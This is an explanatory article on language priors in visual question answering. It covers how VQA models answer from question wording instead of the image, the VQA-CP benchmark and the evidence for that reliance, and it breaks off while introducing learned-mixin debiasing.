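# Language priors in visual question answering and learned-mixin debiasing

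## What is visual question answering, and what is a language prior?

Visual question answering (VQA) is the task of answering a question in ordinary language about an image. For example, a model might be given a photograph and the question "What sport is this?", and return a short answer. Goyal, Khot and colleagues (2016) found in *Making the V in VQA Matter* that, on the first large VQA dataset, a model could answer "tennis" whatever the photograph showed and be right on 41% of the questions beginning "What sport is". Always answering "2" would be right on 39% of the "How many" questions.

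Real VQA models are less crude than this, but many learn much of the same guessing, along with some use of the image. Researchers have tried for about a decade to measure the guessing and train it away. One such method, learned-mixin, was introduced in 2019 and trains a model alongside a deliberately biased one.

### The task and how it is scored

In *VQA*, Agrawal, Lu and colleagues (2015) gave the task the form that most later work kept. They had crowd workers write three questions about each of 204,721 photographs from COCO, a Microsoft collection of everyday scenes. They told the workers to stump an imaginary smart robot that could already name every object in the scene, using questions any human could easily answer by looking. Ten other workers then answered each question in a brief phrase. About 89% of the answers are a single word.

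Ten people often disagree, and sometimes several of them are right ("white", "tan" and "off-white" can all describe the same wall). The accuracy measure therefore gives partial credit. If *n* annotators gave exactly the answer that the model gives, the model earns

$$\text{accuracy} = \min\left(\frac{n}{3},\, 1\right).$$

According to a footnote, the calculation leaves out each of the ten annotators in turn, applies the formula to the remaining nine and averages the ten results, so that machine scores are comparable with human ones. An answer therefore earns 0.3 if one annotator gave it, 0.6 if two did, 0.9 if three did and full credit if four or more did, so *Reassessing Evaluation Practices in Visual Question Answering* (Agrawal, Kajić and colleagues, 2022) writes the same measure as min(1, 0.3*n*).

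Scoring compares the model's answer with the human answers as strings of characters, after converting them to lowercase, changing number words to digits, and removing punctuation and articles. A model that answers "bicycle" when all ten people wrote "bike" scores zero.

Papers usually report accuracy separately for three answer types: yes/no, number and other. Guessing is correct much more often for some types than for others, as the 2015 human results show. Some workers saw both the photograph and the question, while others saw only the question.

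| Answer type | Share of questions | Example | People with the image | People without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/no | 38% | Is this a vegetarian pizza? | 95.8% | 67.6% |
| Number | 12% | How many slices of pizza are there? | 83.4% | 25.8% |
| Other | 49% | What is the mustache made of? | 72.7% | 21.2% |
| All | 100% | | 83.3% | 40.8% |

The 72.7% for "other" questions reflects exact string matching more than human eyesight. A high yes/no score can be misleading, since a model that answered "yes" to everything scored about 71% on that type.

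### What a model computes

In most research on language priors, a VQA model picks its answer from a fixed list. For VQA v2, the dataset that most of these papers use, the list usually has 3,129 entries, which are the correct answers that occur more than eight times in the training data. The model takes in the image and the question, scores each entry, and outputs the one with the highest score. *Robust Visual Question Answering* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2023) contrasts this with generative VQA, in which a model produces the answer piece by piece as text. Current vision-language models, which are large pretrained systems that take in images and text, are generative in this sense.

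A few terms from machine learning come up constantly from here on. The raw scores can be any numbers, positive or negative, and a function called softmax turns them into probabilities that add up to one. For a raw score $z_j$ on answer *j*,

$$p_j = \frac{e^{z_j}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}.$$

Suppose the list had only three answers and a model scored tennis 3, skiing 1 and badminton 0. Softmax would give tennis a probability of 0.84, skiing 0.11 and badminton 0.04. A log-probability is the logarithm of such a number. Adding log-probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so two models' predictions can be combined by addition.

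Training needs a measure of how wrong the model is on each example, called the loss. The standard choice, cross-entropy loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct answer. The model above has a loss of 0.17 if the photograph shows tennis and 2.17 if it shows skiing. Training repeatedly adjusts the model's internal numbers to reduce the average loss over hundreds of thousands of examples.

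### UpDn, the standard model

Most experiments on learned-mixin and competing methods use the bottom-up top-down attention model, or UpDn (also written BUTD). *Bottom-Up and Top-Down Attention for Image Captioning and Visual Question Answering* (Anderson, He and colleagues, 2017) introduced the model, and *Tips and Tricks for Visual Question Answering* (Teney, Anderson and colleagues, 2017) gave the full recipe. The bottom-up part ignores the question. An object detector, trained beforehand and kept fixed, picks out regions of the image that seem to contain objects, 36 of them in one common setting, and describes each with 2,048 numbers. A second network reads the question word by word and condenses it into 512 numbers. The top-down part then scores each region for its relevance to the question, converts the scores into weights with a softmax, and takes the weighted average of the regions.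 For "What color is the hydrant?", most of the weight should fall on the hydrant. The model then multiplies processed versions of the question and the averaged image together, number by number, and a classifier turns the product into scores for 3,129 possible answers.

This design does not force the model to use the image. If the image factor in the product is nearly the same for every photograph, the model still produces an answer, but that answer effectively depends only on the question.

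UpDn departs from the textbook account in one respect. Because a question can have several acceptable answers, it does not make them compete through a softmax. It passes each score through a sigmoid, a function that squeezes one number into the range from 0 to 1 without regard to the others, and trains each result towards the credit $s_j$ that the human annotators' answers imply. With $\hat{s}_j$ for the model's output, the loss on one question is

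$$L = -\sum_j \left[ s_j \log \hat{s}_j + (1 - s_j)\log(1 - \hat{s}_j) \right],$$

which is cross-entropy applied to thousands of small yes-or-no decisions. The detail matters for anyone comparing formulas with code. Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019), in *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*, the paper that introduced learned-mixin, wrote their equations with a softmax, but for UpDn they applied them to each candidate answer as its own two-class problem.

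UpDn won the 2017 VQA Challenge with 70.3% on VQA v2. It is a weak model by later standards. *Visual Question Answering* (de Faria, Bastos and colleagues, 2023) reports a best result of 84.03% on the same benchmark. Researchers studying language priors kept using UpDn, which makes their results easier to compare with one another but harder to extend to newer models.

### The datasets

VQA v1 is the 2015 dataset described above. VQA v2, from Goyal and colleagues, adds a second, similar photograph to most questions, chosen so that the answer changes, and contains about 1.1 million image-question pairs. Hudson and Manning (2019), in *GQA*, used a program to generate 22 million questions from detailed annotations of 113,000 photographs. They then cut these to a balanced set of 1.7 million in which common answers are less dominant.

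### The language prior

A language prior, $P(A \mid Q)$, is the probability of each answer given only the question text, as learned from training data.

The condition on *Q* matters because a dataset can have equal numbers of "yes" and "no" answers overall, yet a model could still guess most of them correctly from the wording of the questions. Goyal and colleagues noted that in VQA v1, the answer was "yes" for 98% of questions starting "Is there a clock" and "no" for 69% of questions starting "Is the man standing".

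A model can often guess the answer from the first few words of the question. The VQA data sort questions into 65 types by their opening words, such as "what color is" or "how many", and each type has its own common answers. The rest of the question can refine the guess. For example, "What color is the" suggests white, while "What color is the banana?" suggests yellow. Recent work on vision-language models tends to use a broader term. *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (Singla, Garg and colleagues, 2026), for instance, uses "textual priors" to mean the phrasing of the question together with knowledge memorised in pretraining.

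The direct way to measure the prior's effect is to train a question-only model, which answers without seeing the image. The 2015 paper included several. The best reached 50.4% accuracy, against 57.8% for the same kind of model with the image added. It also beat people who answered without the image, who scored 40.8% on a closely related test set. Presumably the model did better because it had learned from several hundred thousand answers what this dataset's annotators usually say, which was more useful here than the people's common sense.

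### When the prior helps and when it misleads

Whether this counts as a fault depends on the test. In-domain test data have the same distribution as the training data, usually because both come from a random split of one collection. Out-of-distribution (OOD) test data differ from the training data by design. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the difference with a toy experiment in which a small network was trained to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons in the other two corners. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement. When the shapes moved to other corners, its accuracy fell to chance, because it had learned the positions and ignored the shapes.

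Position was a shortcut, meaning a pattern that predicts answers in the training data without the reasoning the task is meant to require. An in-domain test cannot expose a shortcut because the pattern holds there too. The language prior can also be a shortcut. The VQA-CP benchmark tests for reliance on it by re-splitting the VQA data so that each question type has different common answers in training and test.

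Yet the prior is also real information, and a perfectly rational guesser would use it. Bayes' rule gives the probability of an answer *A* once the image *I* is known:

$$P(A \mid I, Q) \propto P(A \mid Q)\; P(I \mid A, Q).$$

The first factor is the prior, and the second is the evidence from the image. Suppose that tennis is ten times as common as badminton among the training answers, and that a blurred photograph of someone with a racket is twice as likely to come from a badminton game. The odds are then five to one for tennis, so "tennis" is the right guess on in-domain data. On a test set where badminton is ten times as common as tennis, the same guess is badly wrong, because the odds are twenty to one for badminton. With a sharp photograph, which might favour badminton by a thousand to one, the training prior would hardly matter on either dataset.

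So a model can fail on OOD data for two different reasons. It may give the image appropriate weight but rely on a prior that no longer holds, which should cause errors mainly on unclear images. Or it may give the image too little weight and answer "tennis" even when the image clearly shows a shuttlecock. People who complain about language priors usually mean the second. A drop in OOD accuracy alone does not show which reason applies.

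Researchers have disagreed about how much to fault a model for relying on language priors. In *Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer*, which introduced VQA-CP, Agrawal, Batra and colleagues (2017) argued that a model which answers for the right reasons should recognise black at test time even if "white" was the most common colour in training. Hudson and Manning replied that such a test penalises models, "maybe unjustly", for learning true features of their training data, and that an educated guess is "a legitimate choice" when other information is missing. Both points seem right to me, the first for photographs that show the answer plainly and the second for those that do not.

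How much a wrong guess matters depends on who is asking. Someone who cannot see a banana and asks what colour it is probably wants to know whether it is still green, and a model that answers "yellow" from the wording alone doesn't help them. However, Clark and colleagues found that their debiasing methods usually lowered in-domain accuracy while raising it on out-of-distribution data, because the patterns they suppressed were helpful wherever the test data resembled the training data.

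## How was it shown that models answer from the question?

The simplest test is to remove the image. In the paper that introduced VQA-CP, Agrawal and colleagues answered every VQA v2 question with the most common training answer for its question type, which scored 32.06%. A neural network that saw the whole question but no image scored 43.01%. That is 72% of the score of the strongest model they tested with images, the 2016 VQA Challenge winner MCB (multimodal compact bilinear pooling), which scored 59.71%.

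The image helped much more with some types of question than with others. On questions in the "other" category, MCB scored 51.76% and the blind network 27.20%, but the gap was 10 points on yes/no questions and less than 7 on number questions. For a few question types in the original 2015 dataset, the image did not help at all. Agrawal and colleagues found that a question-only model scored 43.78% on "how many" questions, while the version with the image scored 40.33%. But on "what kind" questions, the image raised accuracy from 27.78% to 42.72%.

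The same pattern appeared on DAQUAR, a dataset earlier than VQA. In *Ask Your Neurons*, Malinowski, Rohrbach and Fritz (2015) reported that their best question-only model scored 17.15% and their best model with images scored 19.43%. People who answered without the images scored 7.86%.

A blind model's score shows only that guessing without the image works on a dataset. A model given the image might get the same questions right by using it, so researchers had to test models with the image to find out whether they did.

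### Testing models that have the image

In *Analyzing the Behavior of Visual Question Answering Models*, Agrawal, Batra and Parikh (2016) measured how often three models trained on VQA v1 gave the same answer to a question when the image changed. They used the 263 questions, like "How many zebras?", that occur with at least 25 different images in the validation data. A simple network without attention, which did not weight the regions of an image, gave the same answer for at least half the images on 56% of these questions. For two models with attention, the figures were 42% and 40%.

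A model can give the same answer for different images and be correct. People wrote the questions while looking at the photographs, so they asked "What covers the ground?" when snow covered it, and "snow" was right every time. On questions where the simple network repeated one answer for just over half the images, its accuracy averaged 56%, slightly above its overall 54%. The repetition is therefore weak evidence of a fault, but it does show that models could gain accuracy on this dataset by repeating answers.

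The same researchers fed the models only the beginning of each question. With half the words, the simple network already gave its final answer to 40% of the questions and reached 68% of its full accuracy. The models with attention already gave their final answers to 49% and 45% of the questions.

In another comparison, they replaced either the image or the question with an average one. Restoring the question changed the answers about 40% more than restoring the image did, and they concluded that these models' answers depend mostly on the question. But some of that difference is unavoidable, because only the question indicates whether the answer should be a colour or a number.

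All of these tests used data on which the guesses were often right. To find out how much guessing could hurt accuracy, researchers needed data on which it would fail.

### Two photographs for each question

Zhang, Goyal and colleagues (2015), in *Yin and Yang*, tried this first with yes/no questions about clip-art scenes, asking crowd workers to change each scene as little as possible so that the answer flipped. For example, a worker could flip the answer to "Is a cloud covering the sun?" by dragging the sun into open sky. Workers could not do this for every scene (the clip-art library had no rain, for example), but question-only models still did no better than chance on the balanced data. A question-only network had answered more than 78% of yes/no questions correctly on the ordinary VQA photographs.

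Real photographs were not that easy to edit in 2016, so for VQA v2 Goyal and colleagues searched for a second photograph. For each image and question, they found the 24 most similar images in the collection, using the internal features of an image-recognition network to measure similarity. A worker saw these 24 images with the question and its answer, and picked one for which the answer was different but the question still made sense (for example, "What is the woman doing?" needs a picture with a woman in it). Ten other workers then answered the question for the new image.

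For 22% of the questions, the workers found no suitable image among the 24. Sometimes the object in question was so small that the similar images didn't contain it, and sometimes the required answer was rare, as with a banana that is not yellow. In about 9% of cases the new image had the same most common answer as the old one, because people disagreed or the worker had made a mistake. Still, the entropy of the answers within each question type, a measure of how evenly they are spread, rose by 56% on average.

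The question-only network's accuracy fell from 48.21% on the old data to 43.01% on the new, which is fairly close to the maximum for a model that cannot see the photographs. If every question had a perfect partner, such a model would give the same answer to both photographs and get one wrong, so it could not score much above 50%. The questions without partners raise this limit a little.

The limit applies to one model at a time. *DatBench* (DatologyAI team, 2026) repeated the blind test with a pool of 27 recent vision-language models and found that more than 70% of VQA v2 samples could be answered correctly without the image. Different models can guess different halves of a pair, so this figure is not comparable with the 43% from a single network.

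Models given images did worse on the balanced data too. When Goyal and colleagues trained MCB on the old data, it scored 60.36% on the old validation set and 54.22% on the balanced one. Its yes/no accuracy fell by almost 11 points. They attributed the losses to language priors, which probably explain most of the yes/no drop. But the paired photographs are hard to tell apart, so some of the loss may come from weak vision.

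Training on the balanced data helped somewhat. One model with attention gave the same answer to both photographs in 59.9% of pairs when trained on the old data and in 49.4% when trained on the balanced data. The share of pairs on which it got both answers right rose only from 13.5% to 17.7%.

VQA v2 made the language prior less informative, but a model could still benefit from it because the training and test data came from the same balanced collection. Any imbalance that remained in the training data was also present in the test data.

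### How VQA-CP changes the prior

VQA-CP (for "changing priors") removes this advantage. Agrawal and colleagues built it entirely from existing questions and photographs in VQA v2. They merged the training and validation data, leaving out the original test data because its answers are not public, and split the result again as follows.

1. Put all examples with the same question type and the same correct answer into one group. "What color is the dog?" with the answer "white" joins "What color is the plate?" with the answer "white". The same question about a black dog goes into a different group.
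2. Go through the groups one at a time, and assign each to the test set unless it is already in the training set.
3. After each assignment, list the words in the question types and answers of the test groups that do not yet occur in any training group. From the groups not yet assigned, pick the one that covers the most of these words and put it in the training set.
4. Stop when the test set holds about a third of the data, and put everything left over in the training set.

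Suppose the group "what color is the" with the answer "red" goes to the test set. The model will now need the word "red", so the procedure might put the group "what color are the" with the answer "red" in the training set. The model can then learn what red looks like without learning that "red" is a common answer to questions that begin "What color is the". The procedure is called greedy because it takes the best available group at each step without planning ahead.

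The VQA-CP training questions contain 99.01% of the distinct words in the test questions, excluding words such as "is" and "the", and the 1,000 most common training answers cover 95.72% of the test answers. Unfamiliar words can therefore seldom be the reason a model fails on the test set.

The training set has about 438,000 questions on 121,000 images, and the test set has about 220,000 questions on 98,000 images. Ma and colleagues give the total as 219,000 images, which must count many of them twice. The merged data contain only the 123,287 COCO training and validation images, so at least about 95,000 must appear in both sets, with different questions. Because of this overlap, unfamiliar images can't explain a drop in accuracy either.

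The best-known example of a changed prior comes from VQA-CP v1, the version built from VQA v1, where the most common answer to "what sport" questions is "tennis" in training and "skiing" in the test set. In VQA-CP v2, the most common answer to these questions changes from "tennis" to "baseball" between training and test. For "what color" questions in v2, the common training answers are "white" and "black", while the most common test answer is "red".

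Yes/no questions change the most because they have few answers other than "yes" and "no" to divide between training and test. If the "no" group of a question type goes to training and the "yes" group to the test, the model trains on almost nothing but "no" for that type. This happened to "is there a" questions in VQA-CP v1, and every model's accuracy on them fell by about 70%.

The division also breaks up the pairs of VQA v2. Two photographs with the same question but different answers belong to different groups, so one can end up in the training set and the other in the test set.

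### How much accuracy fell

Agrawal and colleagues trained one copy of each model on VQA v2 and another on VQA-CP, then tested each copy on the matching test data (the validation set, for VQA v2). Besides MCB, they tested three other models. A basic network combines the question with the whole image. Stacked attention networks (SAN) use the question to weight regions of the image in more than one step. Neural module networks (NMN) assemble a network from small parts according to the grammar of the question.

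| Model | Sees the image? | VQA v2 | VQA-CP v2 | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commonest answer per question type | No | 32.06% | 8.76% | 23.30 |
| Question-only network | No | 43.01% | 15.95% | 27.06 |
| Basic network | Yes | 51.61% | 19.73% | 31.88 |
| NMN | Yes | 51.62% | 27.47% | 24.15 |
| SAN | Yes | 52.02% | 24.96% | 27.06 |
| MCB | Yes | 59.71% | 36.33% | 23.38 |

The top row should score zero on VQA-CP, since the most common training answer for a question type should never be the correct test answer. It scores 8.76% because the ten annotators sometimes disagree and the accuracy measure gives credit for minority answers.

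SAN and the question-only network lost exactly the same number of points, so SAN led by nine points on both datasets, as if the image added a fixed amount to a guess from the question. The exact match must be a coincidence, and averages can hide a lot of variation, but the similar drops are hard to reconcile with the idea that SAN mostly gets its answers from the image.

The results by answer type are more informative. On yes/no questions, the four models with images scored between 34% and 41%, which is below chance. Weak vision alone would leave a model near chance, so these models must have learned something that favored wrong answers. On number questions, all four scored between 11% and 12%, about the same as the blind network. MCB did much better on "other" questions, where it scored 40.57%, down from 51.76% originally, while the blind network fell to 7.11%. MCB evidently used the image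 a good deal for some questions and hardly at all for others.

The ranking also changed. SAN led NMN by 0.4 points on VQA v2 but trailed it by 2.5 points on VQA-CP. The 0.4-point lead was small, but the order also reversed on the v1 data, where SAN had led by a full point. The model that coped worse with a changed prior could therefore score higher on an in-domain test.

An unlucky division of the data does not explain the drop. Agrawal and colleagues made four versions of VQA-CP v2 with different random seeds, and SAN scored between 22.69% and 26.07% on them. (On all four it did worse than GVQA, a model they had designed to resist the prior.)

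A weakness of their comparison is that the two scores in each row come from two copies of a model trained on different data. Teney, Kafle and colleagues (2020), in *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing*, avoided this by using one copy of UpDn for both scores. They held back 8,000 examples from the VQA-CP training data, trained the model on the rest, and tested it on the held-back examples and the VQA-CP test set.

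| UpDn trained on VQA-CP | Held-back training examples | VQA-CP test |
|---|---|---|
| Yes/no | 79.45% | 42.98% |
| Number | 49.59% | 12.18% |
| Other | 55.66% | 43.95% |
| All | 64.73% | 38.82% |

The loss is about the same size as in the 2018 results, and again most of it is in yes/no and number questions.

### What a drop can mean

VQA-CP changes only the correlation between the first few words of a question and its answer, so a large drop in accuracy shows that a model depended on that correlation. Teney and colleagues considered this narrowness a weakness of the benchmark, since a model may also have learned shortcuts from the images or from combinations of objects and words. For example, COCO contains a surprising number of people surfing and playing Wii. A model that relied on such patterns could still do well on VQA-CP if they also held in the test set. A better score is also ambiguous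 because some methods turned out to exploit the way the test set was built.

*The Artificial Intelligence Cognitive Examination* (2025), a survey of tests for models that handle images and text, goes further, saying that accuracy drops on VQA-CP "directly reveal the extent of shortcut learning". That claim is too strong, since even a perfectly rational guesser would lose some accuracy when the prior changes.

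VQA-CP also requires models to combine familiar things in new ways more often than ordinary tests do. The 2016 tests by Agrawal and colleagues included a question about the colour of some safety cones, which were green. The model had seen orange cones and green objects of other kinds in training, but no green cones, and it got the answer wrong. Nearly every VQA-CP test question pairs a question type with an answer that rarely or never went with it in training. This is arguably unfair for yes/no questions, because if "no" was almost always right for "is there a" questions, the training data gave the model hardly any reason to check the picture.

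A wrong answer that matches the prior also doesn't prove that the model overlooked the relevant part of the image. Wu and Mooney (2019), in *Self-Critical Reasoning for Robust Visual Question Answering*, describe a VQA-CP photograph of a man eating a banana. When asked what the man was eating, UpDn answered "hot dog", which was much more common than "banana" in the training data. But the banana was the part of the image that contributed most to this answer.

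## Why does ordinary training produce this reliance?

Ordinary training changes a model in whatever way lowers its average loss. Learning which answers usually go with which questions lowers the loss a great deal, and a model can do it without the image.

### The loss in a small example

Suppose that in a training set, the answer to questions beginning "What sport" is tennis 80% of the time, skiing 10% and soccer 10%. (These invented figures are more lopsided than the real ones.) Whatever the photograph shows, an untrained model gives each of the three answers a probability of one third, so its loss is ln 3, or 1.10 nats (the unit of loss when using natural logarithms).

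If the model learns to give each answer its training frequency, the expected loss becomes

$$-0.8\ln 0.8 - 0.1\ln 0.1 - 0.1\ln 0.1 = 0.64.$$

Learning the prior removes about 42% of the loss before the model has learned any vision. To remove the remaining 0.64 nats, the model must use the image. A model that could always tell the three sports apart would bring the loss to zero, even on this skewed data. The loss therefore explains why a model learns the prior first, but not why it would stop before learning to use the image.

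How much the model relies on answer frequencies depends on how accurate its visual features are. Suppose 80% of the training answers are "tennis", 10% are "skiing" and 10% are a third sport, and the features point to the right sport 60% of the time and to each of the other two 20% of the time. When they point to skiing, Bayes' rule still gives tennis a probability of 67% and skiing only 25%, so the model answers "tennis". The features would have to be right more than 80% of the time before the best guess was ever anything else. At 60%, they lower the loss only from 0.64 to 0.56.

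If the three sports were equally common, the same features would lower the loss by about twice as much, from 1.10 to 0.95, and the model would answer "skiing" whenever those features indicated skiing. Either balanced data or perfect vision would be enough for the model to get many of the skiing photographs right, but with neither it gets all of them wrong.

### Why the question is easier to learn from

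Goyal and colleagues called language "a simpler signal for learning" than images. A model needs to recognise only 65 question openings to learn the usual answers to each question type, and a word is the same every time it occurs. Visual features are much less dependable. In *How Transferable are Reasoning Patterns in VQA?*, Kervadec, Jaunet and colleagues (2021) point out that the object detectors behind most VQA models of the time often mislabelled or missed the object that a question was about, in which case even a perfect reasoner would have to guess.

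People wrote the questions while looking at the photograph, which made guessing even easier. Goyal and colleagues found that answering "yes" to every VQA v1 question beginning "Do you see a" scored 87%. In-domain tests did not discourage such guessing. Agrawal and colleagues noted that "tennis" was the most common answer to "what sport" questions in both the training and the validation data of VQA v1.

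Training can also widen a small initial advantage of one input over another. *Modality Competition* (2022), a mathematical analysis of networks with two kinds of input, shows that for each class of answer the network quickly learns the features of one input and barely learns those of the other. In this analysis, the network's random starting values determine which input it learns from. In the experiments in *Characterizing and overcoming the greedy nature of learning* (2022), many networks also came to rely on one input and ignore the other. These results are not about VQA. In VQA, the question probably gains the advantage more often than chance would predict, because it is easier to learn from.

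Guo, Nie and colleagues (2020), in *Loss re-scaling VQA*, examined the loss on mistakes that a trained UpDn model made on its own training questions. On "how many" questions, the loss was large when the model gave a rare number and the right answer was "2", but much smaller when the model said "2" and the right answer was a rare number. They concluded that late in training the model gets little correction for wrongly guessing the common answer.

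Guo and colleagues looked only at mistakes, so their result doesn't contradict the example above, where a model that has learned the frequencies has a loss of 2.30 on a skiing photograph and only 0.22 on a tennis one. A model presumably gives an answer other than "2" only when it is fairly confident, so its loss is large when "2" was right. They also compared equal numbers of each kind of mistake, so their comparison doesn't show which kind matters more in training as a whole.

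Guo and colleagues' other evidence is weaker. The gradients in the part of UpDn that processes the question, which indicate how strongly training is pushing to change it, kept growing while those in the final classifier shrank. They attributed the language prior to the question-processing part, but they did not make the same gradient comparison for the part that processes the image.

### Changing how common the common answers are

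If skewed data cause the reliance, making the data more skewed should increase it. Si, Meng and colleagues (2022) tested this with UpDn in *Language Prior Is Not the Only Shortcut*. They grouped VQA questions that shared a feature, such as the question type, a keyword like "grass" or an object in the photograph. Within each skewed group, they classed answers with fewer than 1.2 times the average number of examples as the tail and the more common answers as the head. They then trained the model on different mixtures of head and tail examples, keeping the total number the same.

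As the share of training examples with common answers (the head) grew, accuracy on head questions rose quickly, then levelled off once the share reached about 30%. Accuracy on questions with rare answers (the tail) kept falling. In the original data, the head makes up about 84% of the examples in the skewed question types, according to the counts that Si and colleagues give for a random sample.

The total number of training examples was fixed, so every added head example replaced a tail example. Tail accuracy therefore fell partly because the model had fewer chances to learn what the rare answers look like.

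Kervadec, Antipov and colleagues (2020), in *Roses are Red, Violets are Blue... But Should VQA expect Them To?*, made a similar comparison on GQA. They trained one version of UpDn on the balanced training data and others on the original, unbalanced data. The unbalanced set is ten times as large, so they split it into ten parts, trained one version on each and averaged the scores. The table gives accuracy on all questions and on questions with rare answers, under three increasingly strict definitions of "rare".

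| Test questions | Trained on balanced GQA | Trained on unbalanced GQA | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 60.7% | 59.8% | 0.9 |
| Rare answers | 45.4% | 41.9% | 3.5 |
| Rarer answers | 33.8% | 29.5% | 4.3 |
| Rarest answers | 24.6% | 18.3% | 6.3 |

The model trained on skewed data had almost the same total accuracy as the one trained on balanced data, but its accuracy on the rarest answers was a quarter lower. This is good evidence that skewed data make a model worse on rare answers. But the model trained on balanced data also did badly on them, scoring 24.6% against 60.7% overall. GQA's balancing only reduces the skew, so the remaining skew may explain part of that gap, and poor vision may explain another part.

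### Giving a model perfect vision

To test the effect of vision, Kervadec, Jaunet and colleagues trained two versions of a small model based on LXMERT, a transformer model for VQA. The standard version received features from an object detector. The other, which they called an oracle, received the correct label and position of every object in the scene from GQA's human annotations. Its input did not indicate which objects the question was about. The researchers compared the two versions on questions with common answers and questions with rare ones.

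The standard model's accuracy dropped sharply as answers became rarer, while the oracle's changed much less. De Faria and colleagues reported accuracies of close to 60% on common answers and 22% on rare ones for the standard model, and close to 90% and around 80% for the oracle. *VisQA* (2021), which describes a tool for inspecting such models, gives nearly the same figures for rare answers. In the 2020 study by Kervadec and colleagues, a similar oracle was also almost as accurate on rare answers as on common ones. It seldom gave a common answer when a rare one was correct, whereas the full-sized LXMERT did so on 25% of questions under a loose definition of "rare" and 42% under a strict one.

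This is the strongest evidence for the weak-perception explanation. The oracle also trained on skewed answers but relied on the prior far less, so skewed answers alone are evidently not enough to make a model guess.

However, the experiment probably exaggerates the benefit of better vision for ordinary VQA. A program wrote the GQA questions from the same kind of annotations that the oracle received, so the oracle's input was unusually well suited to the questions. People ask about things that no list of objects contains, such as whether a man looks tired. Kervadec and colleagues acknowledge that GQA is a constrained setting and that they have no formal proof that the oracle reasons.

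### The end of the question matters too

The examples so far attribute the prior to the question's first few words. In *An Empirical Study on the Language Modal in Visual Question Answering*, Peng, Wei and colleagues (2023) tested whether the rest of the question also carries bias. They split each question in two, so "What color is the flower?" became "what color is" and "the flower". Then they trained six models on whole questions and tested them on one part at a time.

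On VQA-CP, all six models did better with the question's ending than with its opening. UpDn scored 28.75% with endings and 21.70% with openings, and for LXMERT the gap was almost 16 points. On VQA v2, three models did slightly better with endings, while UpDn and two others did better with openings. Peng and colleagues concluded that endings contribute more to language bias than openings do.

The VQA-CP results cannot support that, because the benchmark is designed to make question openings misleading. Testing models that have the image is also a problem, since a model given "the flower" and a photograph of a red flower might answer "red" based on the photograph.

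Testing a question-only model on VQA v2 avoids both problems. Peng and colleagues trained this model on one part of each question and tested it on whole VQA v2 questions. It scored 35.68% after training on endings and 33.33% after training on openings, compared with 45.09% after training on whole questions. When they trained it on whole questions and tested it on one part, it scored 31.73% on openings and 25.90% on endings. Endings therefore carry a good deal of bias, perhaps about as much as openings. A method that removes only the link between question types and answers would still let a model learn to associate bananas with yellow.

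### Skewed data or weak perception?

The two explanations imply different remedies. If skewed data are the main cause, changing the data or the loss should make a model use the image more, even with the same visual features. If weak perception is the main cause, those changes will mostly remove a useful guess without providing anything better, so accuracy will fall on common answers and rise little on rare ones. The model will instead need better visual features or better training in how to use them.

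Guo and colleagues changed the loss by giving each answer a weight of (1 − *p*)/*p*, where *p* is its share of the training answers for that question type. An answer with an 80% share gets a weight of 0.25, and one with a 4% share gets 24. They then smoothed the weights and capped the largest ones. The table shows the effect on UpDn and on LXMERT, which was pretrained on a large collection of images and sentences.

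| Model and test data | Ordinary loss | Re-weighted loss |
|---|---|---|
| UpDn, VQA-CP v2 | 38.80% | 47.09% |
| LXMERT, VQA-CP v2 | 51.78% | 66.40% |
| UpDn, VQA v2 | 62.07% | 55.50% |
| LXMERT, VQA v2 | 73.06% | 69.76% |

UpDn and LXMERT both gained accuracy on VQA-CP and lost accuracy on VQA v2, as expected after weakening a prior that hurts on VQA-CP and helps on VQA v2. LXMERT gained more and lost less, which fits the idea that re-weighting works better when a model has good visual information to use, though LXMERT differs from UpDn in many other ways. Its starting score on VQA-CP is also uncertain, since Peng and colleagues measured only 43.29% with ordinary training.

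Some of the gains on VQA-CP may come from favouring rare answers rather than from better use of the image. Before smoothing, the answer with an 80% share has a total weight of 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.2, while the one with a 4% share has a total weight of 0.04 × 24 = 0.96. These weights more than cancel the prior, which helps when the rare answers are common in the test set.

Kervadec, Jaunet and colleagues first trained a model on perfect visual input, then continued its training with ordinary detector features. It scored 48.5% on rare answers and 55.5% on common ones, compared with 42.9% and 49.5% for a model trained only on detector features. They took this as a sign of less dependence on bias, but the gap between common and rare answers did not shrink, so it looks more like a general improvement.

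Recent work on vision-language models supports both explanations. In *What Does the Visual Encoder Buy?*, Ge, Li and Qiu (2026) trained small models on raw image patches, without a pretrained visual component. On images of documents, the loss fell by 0.83 nats between 1 billion and 40 billion training tokens (pieces of text or image). Replacing the image with plain grey never raised the loss by more than 0.11 nats, so nearly all of the improvement came from language, much as in the tennis example.

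They then put a pretrained visual encoder in front of one of these models and trained it on the same data. Replacing a grey image with the real document now lowered the loss by 47%, compared with 6% to 8% without the encoder. Since only the visual part had changed, this is strong evidence that poor perception can keep a model from using the image. But larger public models without a separate encoder do learn to use document layout after training on far more images, so the barrier is not permanent.

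On the other side, Lee and Hwang (2026), in *Focusing Where Vision Matters*, blame training data in which many answers need no image and every word counts equally in the loss. For example, giving one model the image lowered its loss on the word "black" by 6.08 nats but on "the" by only 0.03. They found that training only on the examples and words for which the image helped most made models use the image better, with much less data. Singla and colleagues improved a model's accuracy by 17 to 27 points on their benchmark while keeping its visual part frozen. Some of that gain may come from learning the expected answer format, but the model's vision can hardly have been the only obstacle.

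Learned-mixin compensates for skewed data by changing how UpDn learns from the answers. It does not change the object detector, so it can help only where the detector's features already distinguish the right answer from the most common one.

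## How can a deliberately biased model help train an unbiased one?

The two-stage method of Clark and colleagues uses a second model during training to guess answers from language priors, so the main model gains little by learning to guess too.

1. Train a bias-only model, which sees the misleading pattern and nothing else. On VQA-CP it sees only which of the 65 types a question belongs to, so the most it can learn is how often each answer goes with each type. Then freeze it, so that later training cannot change it.
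2. Train the main model (UpDn, for VQA) on the same examples. For each one, combine the two models' predictions, compute the loss on the combined prediction, and use that loss to adjust the main model alone.

At test time, the main model answers by itself.

### Multiplying the two predictions

The simplest way to combine the predictions is the bias product. If *p* stands for the main model's probabilities and *b* for the bias-only model's, the combined prediction is

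$$\hat{p} = \text{softmax}(\log p + \log b).$$

This multiplies the two models' probabilities for each answer and rescales the results.

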